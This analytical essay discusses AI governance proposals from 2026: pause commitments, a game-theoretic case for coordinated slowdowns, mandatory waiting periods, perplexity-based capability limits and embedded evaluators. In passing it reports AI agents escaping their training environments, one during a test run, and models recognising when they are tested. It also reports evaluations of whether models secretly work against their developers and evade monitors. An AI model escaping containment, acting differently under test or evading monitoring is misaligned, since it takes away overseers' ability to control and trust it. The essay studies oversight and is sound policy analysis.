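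Giving each reviewer a veto makes a difference even if each one misses most problems. Suppose three reviewers work independently, and each has a 30% chance of spotting a serious hole in a safety case. If two of them have to object, they stop the run about 22% of the time. If one objection is enough, they stop it about 66% of the time. A veto also causes more unnecessary stops. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound cases, about 14% of sound cases are blocked.

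Real reviewers aren't independent, because they read the same documents and work for the same employer. If the documents leave out the crucial fact, all three may miss it. The dissent report is meant to help with this, but its author needs enough time and access to look beyond what the training team wrote.

The guidelines also make the leader of a training run accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and include this in the leader's performance review. That gives the leader a reason to be careful, but also a reason to describe an incident as minor. OpenAI therefore also needs records that the team can't alter, as the guidelines recommend.

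All the reviewers with a veto are OpenAI executives, so critics can object that the companies are judging themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that seven of the twelve developers it assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors, and that discretionary wording limited what regulators could verify. It concluded that the frameworks might work better for improving a company's own practice than for helping outsiders hold it to account. These findings predate the summer of 2026, and companies have changed their rules since, but OpenAI's own leaders still make its decisions on pausing.

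Letting outsiders inspect the evidence is part of the answer. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who will begin by examining alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether monitors would detect such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

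Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A public report could also come months after the run it criticises. To affect a pause, the assessors would have to give their view before the company restarts, even if its leaders still made the final decision.

### Promises to stop

Before 2026, leading developers had written rules about stopping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions in their policies for halting development and deployment if safeguards weren't good enough for the risks. Anthropic, for example, had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

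Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

A serious argument for the change is that a pause may increase the total risk if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its place at the frontier. But the old pledge was most valuable in the situation the new policy excludes, when stopping would be expensive and a competitor was close behind, because a company that is well ahead has less need of a pledge to make it pause.

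Anthropic's conduct since then fits the new policy. In November it delayed its next model, though no incident had forced it to. Mowshowitz had judged in September that Anthropic was in a strong enough position to hold back its most capable models for a while. The delay therefore shows that Anthropic will give up some of a lead, but not what it would do if it were behind. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI ever looks impossible doesn't specify what evidence would convince him.

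OpenAI's commitments are also changing. In August it announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has good reason to, because the old rules focused on model releases and the July attack happened during a test. But a company that writes its own rules can also weaken them, and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI wants countries to adopt compatible ways of deciding when development should slow or stop, which would make the decision depend less on what each company expects its rivals to do.

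## Whether one company can slow down alone

A company that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up or pull further ahead. OpenAI complained on 30 November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its September pause a "real competitive cost".

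### Two companies and one decision

Suppose two equally strong companies, A and B, must each decide whether to slow down. The table shows what each outcome is worth to A on an invented scale that accounts for customers, influence over the industry and the risk of disaster. The values for B are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B slows down | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6 | 1 |
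| A carries on | 8 | 3 |

Both companies would rather slow down together and get 6 points each than carry on together and get 3 each. But each gains 2 points by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by carrying on even if it is certain that the other will slow down, so trust doesn't solve the problem. A penalty can solve it if each company expects to lose more than 2 points for carrying on. If an inspector would notice only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 4 points.

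A company whose leaders really fear an accident may see the choice differently. Suppose A values carrying on alone at only 5, because a reckless race could end badly even for the winner. A now prefers to slow down if B does too, but still doesn't want to be the only one. If p is the chance that B slows down, A should slow down when

6p + 1 × (1 − p) > 5p + 3 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above two-thirds. In this case A doesn't need a penalty, only good evidence that B has slowed down. More rivals make this harder. If A had four, was 90% sure of each, and a single one carrying on would spoil the arrangement, the chance that all four slow down would be about 66%, just under what A needs.

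Altman and Amodei talk as if their companies were in this second position, willing to slow down if the others do. If they are, outside inspection might be enough. But if even one strong competitor is in the first position, the others need a way to penalise it, which in practice means a law.

### What six weeks are worth

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into a single score. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, or about 1.7 points every six weeks. In September 2026, the best models of the two leading companies were about 2 points apart, so a six-week delay could erase most of a lead that size.

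Amodei considers six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Six weeks is also about 12% to 23% of the American lead over China, which he estimates at 6 to 12 months at most.

A week's delay may also mean losing more progress than it used to. ABC News reports that METR, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. If that holds for capabilities in general, a six-week delay now would lose Anthropic as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

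Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's leap on 29 November, the day before Amodei announced his delay. So a close competitor was speeding up through self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to restrict.

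None of this shows that Anthropic has lost customers yet. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. A delay in pretraining affects customers only months later, when the next model would have come out.

### When slowing down alone backfires

Losing customers hurts the company that slows down, but it can also reduce the public benefit if those customers move to a less careful competitor. Suppose companies A and B do the same amount of business, and A expects one escape a year while B, which is less careful, expects three. A slows down, and a fifth of its business moves to B. If escapes are proportional to business, A now expects 0.8 a year and B expects 3.6, so the total rises from four to 4.4. The slowdown makes people safer only if A also uses it to cut its own escapes by more than half, from 0.8 to below 0.4 a year.

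A careful company can therefore do harm if it stops without repairing much. But if the repairs are effective, it can do some good whatever its rivals do, because many of the escapes it prevents would have come from its own systems.

A company that acts alone can also set an example. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own in September, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. That is decent evidence for Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up six weeks of progress, and rivals may be less willing to match the larger commitments.

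### Amodei's five principles

Amodei doesn't think examples are enough. In November he proposed a federal law that would bind every frontier company. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, as well as before selling it. They also report serious incidents publicly.
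2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, mainly for biological and hacking dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. The regulator can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous.
3. Embedded evaluators check on site whether companies follow their safety rules.
4. A waiting period limits how quickly a new model can help build its successors.
5. The law restrains the growth of capabilities directly.

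The law could follow the fifth principle by capping the computing power companies use to make models more capable, or by blocking models that reach a given level of capability without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers the second option and would let an agency set the levels.

A cap on computing power is easier to check, because large data centres are hard to hide and inspectors can count chips. But companies keep learning to do more with the same chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee as saying that such efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. A cap would then slow progress less each year unless the agency kept lowering it. A capability threshold avoids this problem but depends on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

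Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts they would have much force. He writes that Anthropic has already shown, in its response to California's SB 53, that it will write one document for the law and another "for real" (Mowshowitz). The major companies already test their models before release, so the important question is whether a bad result stops anything. He wants Anthropic to explain how the law would ensure that it does.

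The principles would also leave companies exposed to stricter state laws, because Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that had followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

### Making a new model wait

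Under the fourth principle, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Constantin reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Safety and security work can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

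Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait for any model that is much more capable than its predecessors. The wait would start at 60 to 90 days, according to Business Today, UA.News and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), and an agency could extend it considerably. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction under control.

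Making a company wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one matters most when AI development is speeding up. Suppose each generation of models helps build the next in half the time, so that five generations take 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 days, or about 194 days in total. If the company has to wait 60 days before each new model can start helping, the same five take about 434 days, and no later generation can take less than 60 days.

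When each generation depends on the last, the most a company can build is

generations per year = 365 ÷ days of waiting

A 14-day wait allows 26 model generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. OpenAI's last two gaps between flagship releases before the autumn were 77 and 56 days, a rate of about five or six a year. The legal wait would keep the number of generations near its 2026 level, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would let it rise at least fourfold.

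This arithmetic supports a criticism by Andrew Yoon of the safety organisation CivAI. Writing in Common Dreams, he calls the proposed waits "too fast" and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Limiting the number of generations doesn't limit how much each one improves. The agency could partly address this by extending the wait, but only if it is willing to do so while companies tell it how much the delay costs.

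Companies could also get around the rule. Amodei's plan allows them to keep using an older model for research while the new one waits, which would reduce the delay. They could also release a series of small updates, none much more capable than the one before. To prevent that, the agency would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait.

How much a wait helps containment depends on how the company uses it. Security work is exempt from the wait, so the company could use the new model to attack its own systems and help repair them. In the backlog example, a team making 200 fixes a day needed nine days to fix the serious flaws and 120 to fix all of them. A 14-day wait would therefore be long enough to fix the serious flaws, but even a 90-day wait would leave part of the backlog. The wait also starts only after training, and a model can get out during training, as OpenAI's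 did in September.

### Limits that rise with the evidence

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's. In it, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with the limits rising as safety measures improve. They are concerned about more than escapes, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control if people could no longer understand it.

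Requiring proof of safeguards before each new limit resembles Amodei's fifth principle, but under his, an agency would set the thresholds and could block a model. UA.News points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says the details will matter a lot.

OpenAI has been more definite about how to measure progress. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed basing common limits on perplexity together with other measurements. A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next:

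log-perplexity = −(average of the logarithms of those probabilities)

A lower number means better predictions. The figures are OpenAI's, from tests on its internal code. The third column gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) for the right token, assuming the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability for the right token | What appeared at this level |
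|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The next level is about as far from 0.76 as GPT-4 was from GPT-3.5. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at that level but doesn't know what they will be. He sees this uncertainty as a reason to use perplexity, because a company can't test for a skill nobody has thought of. He would like developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

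He also thinks there may be little time to agree. Models could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and he doubts that progress on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies test on different data and train on different mixtures, so their numbers aren't comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses advances outside pretraining, above all written reasoning, which makes models much more capable without improving the score. Finally, some text is unpredictable, so perplexity can only fall so far, and nobody knows the lowest possible value. Near that floor, a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

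The third weakness is serious for containment because a company that had reached a perplexity limit could continue reinforcement learning, which largely produced the skill and persistence that agents used to escape their environments. The company could also change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its perplexity score, so two models built on the same base can have the same score even if only one respects its users' limits.

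Companies usually want their models to look good on tests, but a company close to a limit would be tempted to make its model look worse, which is easier to do. It could test the model on text that is harder to predict, or report the score of an unfinished version. An outside body could prevent some of this by testing every company's finished base model on the same secret text. It would need to measure the result per character rather than per token, because companies divide text into tokens differently.

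Mowshowitz thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several, and he thanks OpenAI for publishing the figures despite the real downsides for the company. But the proposal came from OpenAI alone, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no mention of any other developer agreeing to it. Altman had already described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

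### Inspectors inside the companies

Each of these limits depends on someone being able to check whether a company keeps to it. Anthropic acknowledged this in an earlier proposal for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties over intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Under the proposal, Scientific American reports, the leading companies would all have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed down.

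Amodei wants embedded evaluators to supply that evidence. They would check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them (Amodei). He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

So far, the companies haven't given evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz attributes this to trade secrets, which make real access expensive and annoying even for a company with nothing shameful to hide. Confidentiality also limited what the July investigators could publish, and it will limit Apollo's reports too.

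Checking that a company has slowed down might require less access than checking whether a model is safe. An evaluator would mainly need to see which large training runs are under way, how much computing power they use and which models help with research. A company could share this information without revealing its training methods. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models suggests that outsiders can already produce useful figures on the pace of development when a company gives them access.

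The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also calls for outside scrutiny. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September. The Associated Press (AP) reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Amodei says it recommends steps like his embedded evaluators across the industry (Amodei). The accord gives companies a common minimum, but none of the three measures the AP listed limits how fast they develop AI.

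| Proposal | What is measured | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own wait | Days since training a model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's legal wait | Days since training a much more capable model | A government agency | Unclear |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Capabilities against safety measures | A government agency | Ban on training or deployment |
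| OpenAI's rising limits | Perplexity and other tests, starting with monitoring | Unclear | Unclear |
| White House accord | Internal controls | An outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |

In the two-company example, the voluntary proposals could work if both companies want to slow down together and need only reassurance. Of the five proposals, only the capability thresholds include a definite penalty for a company that would rather keep going.

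### China and models anyone can download

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and the American lead is too short to allow a long delay. Amodei wants Congress to widen the lead by passing three bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Mowshowitz is less worried about the lead, and least worried that Chinese developers could push the frontier forward without following others.

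A slower American frontier would also slow Chinese companies if they mostly follow, since they would have less to copy. If they can lead, each week of American delay brings them a week closer to catching up. The size of the American lead over time is weak evidence of which is true, because a follower and an independent competitor can both be nine months behind.

Open-weight models are another problem, because limits on frontier companies can't keep them from attackers. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, put it under evaluators' oversight or enforce a 60-day wait before it is used to help build another. GLM 5.3, which Epoch's researchers used to attack Firefox, is an open-weight model from a Chinese company.

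But they can give defenders more time before open-weight models reach today's frontier, if those models depend partly on what the frontier companies do first. Escapes from a company's own training are a separate danger. If an American company's agents break into a hospital, the damage is the same whether or not a Chinese model could have done it too.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

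Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because such agreements usually raise prices and deprive customers of better products. A pact between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to hold back their next models could look very much like such an agreement, even if their reasons were good. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

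A law that orders every company to wait avoids most of the legal risk of companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. Without such a law, companies can still act separately and hope that others follow. Anthropic announced its waiting period and OpenAI published its perplexity figures without needing anyone's consent. Shared safety standards are probably easier to defend legally than a shared release date. But legally safer arrangements may do less to reassure a company that fears being the only one to slow down.

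### Who would gain from the rules

Critics accuse Anthropic of trying to shape regulation to suit itself, but they disagree about how. Some share Le Pogam's fear that heavy rules would shut out smaller companies. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion piece on that side, notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers such as fake news and spam, and that these never amounted to a catastrophe.

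That record is a fair reason to ask for evidence before restricting an industry, but the warnings of 2026 follow actual break-ins. The cost to small companies also depends on where the thresholds are set. A rule that applied only to the most capable models wouldn't affect a start-up until it built one, and by then it would probably have raised a lot of money.

Others expect Anthropic to make the rules too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but he says that the company has backed only one federal bill, and that it did none of the sensible things Amodei describes. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the bill, drafted by industry, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. After the draft leaked in October, one of Anthropic's top lobbyists publicly promised to revise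 it, according to UA.News.

As a test, Bullock suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. Anthropic's answer would be better evidence than the essay, because a company gives up little by recommending a law that doesn't exist.

UA.News reports that the economist Alex Tabarrok rejects the charge of regulatory capture, arguing that capture normally happens slowly and in private, while the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. That makes it harder to pass rules that favor the companies, though they could still gain influence later, when an agency works out the technical thresholds and few people are watching.

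Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams quotes them as saying companies would then carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further with a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place. A pause avoids having to judge each model, but somebody would still have to define what counts as advanced development, and Congress would have to accept the risk from countries that didn't pause.

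### Slowing down with shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later, and the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, ABC News reports. A cynic could see the delay as cheap advertising for a company that markets itself as more careful than its rivals.

The opposite worry, that commercial interests will override safety, is at least as serious. Shareholders usually want growth, and Anthropic repeatedly warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to Actualno. That warning prepares investors for costly delays, but it also leaves Anthropic free to put commercial interests first.

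The share price suggests that investors didn't expect a six-week delay to do Anthropic much harm, though other news may have moved the price that day, and it doesn't show what Amodei's motives were. If so, a short delay would harm a company near the front less than its leaders sometimes imply. The same can't be said of a delay long enough to lose the lead, which no frontier company has yet asked its shareholders to accept.
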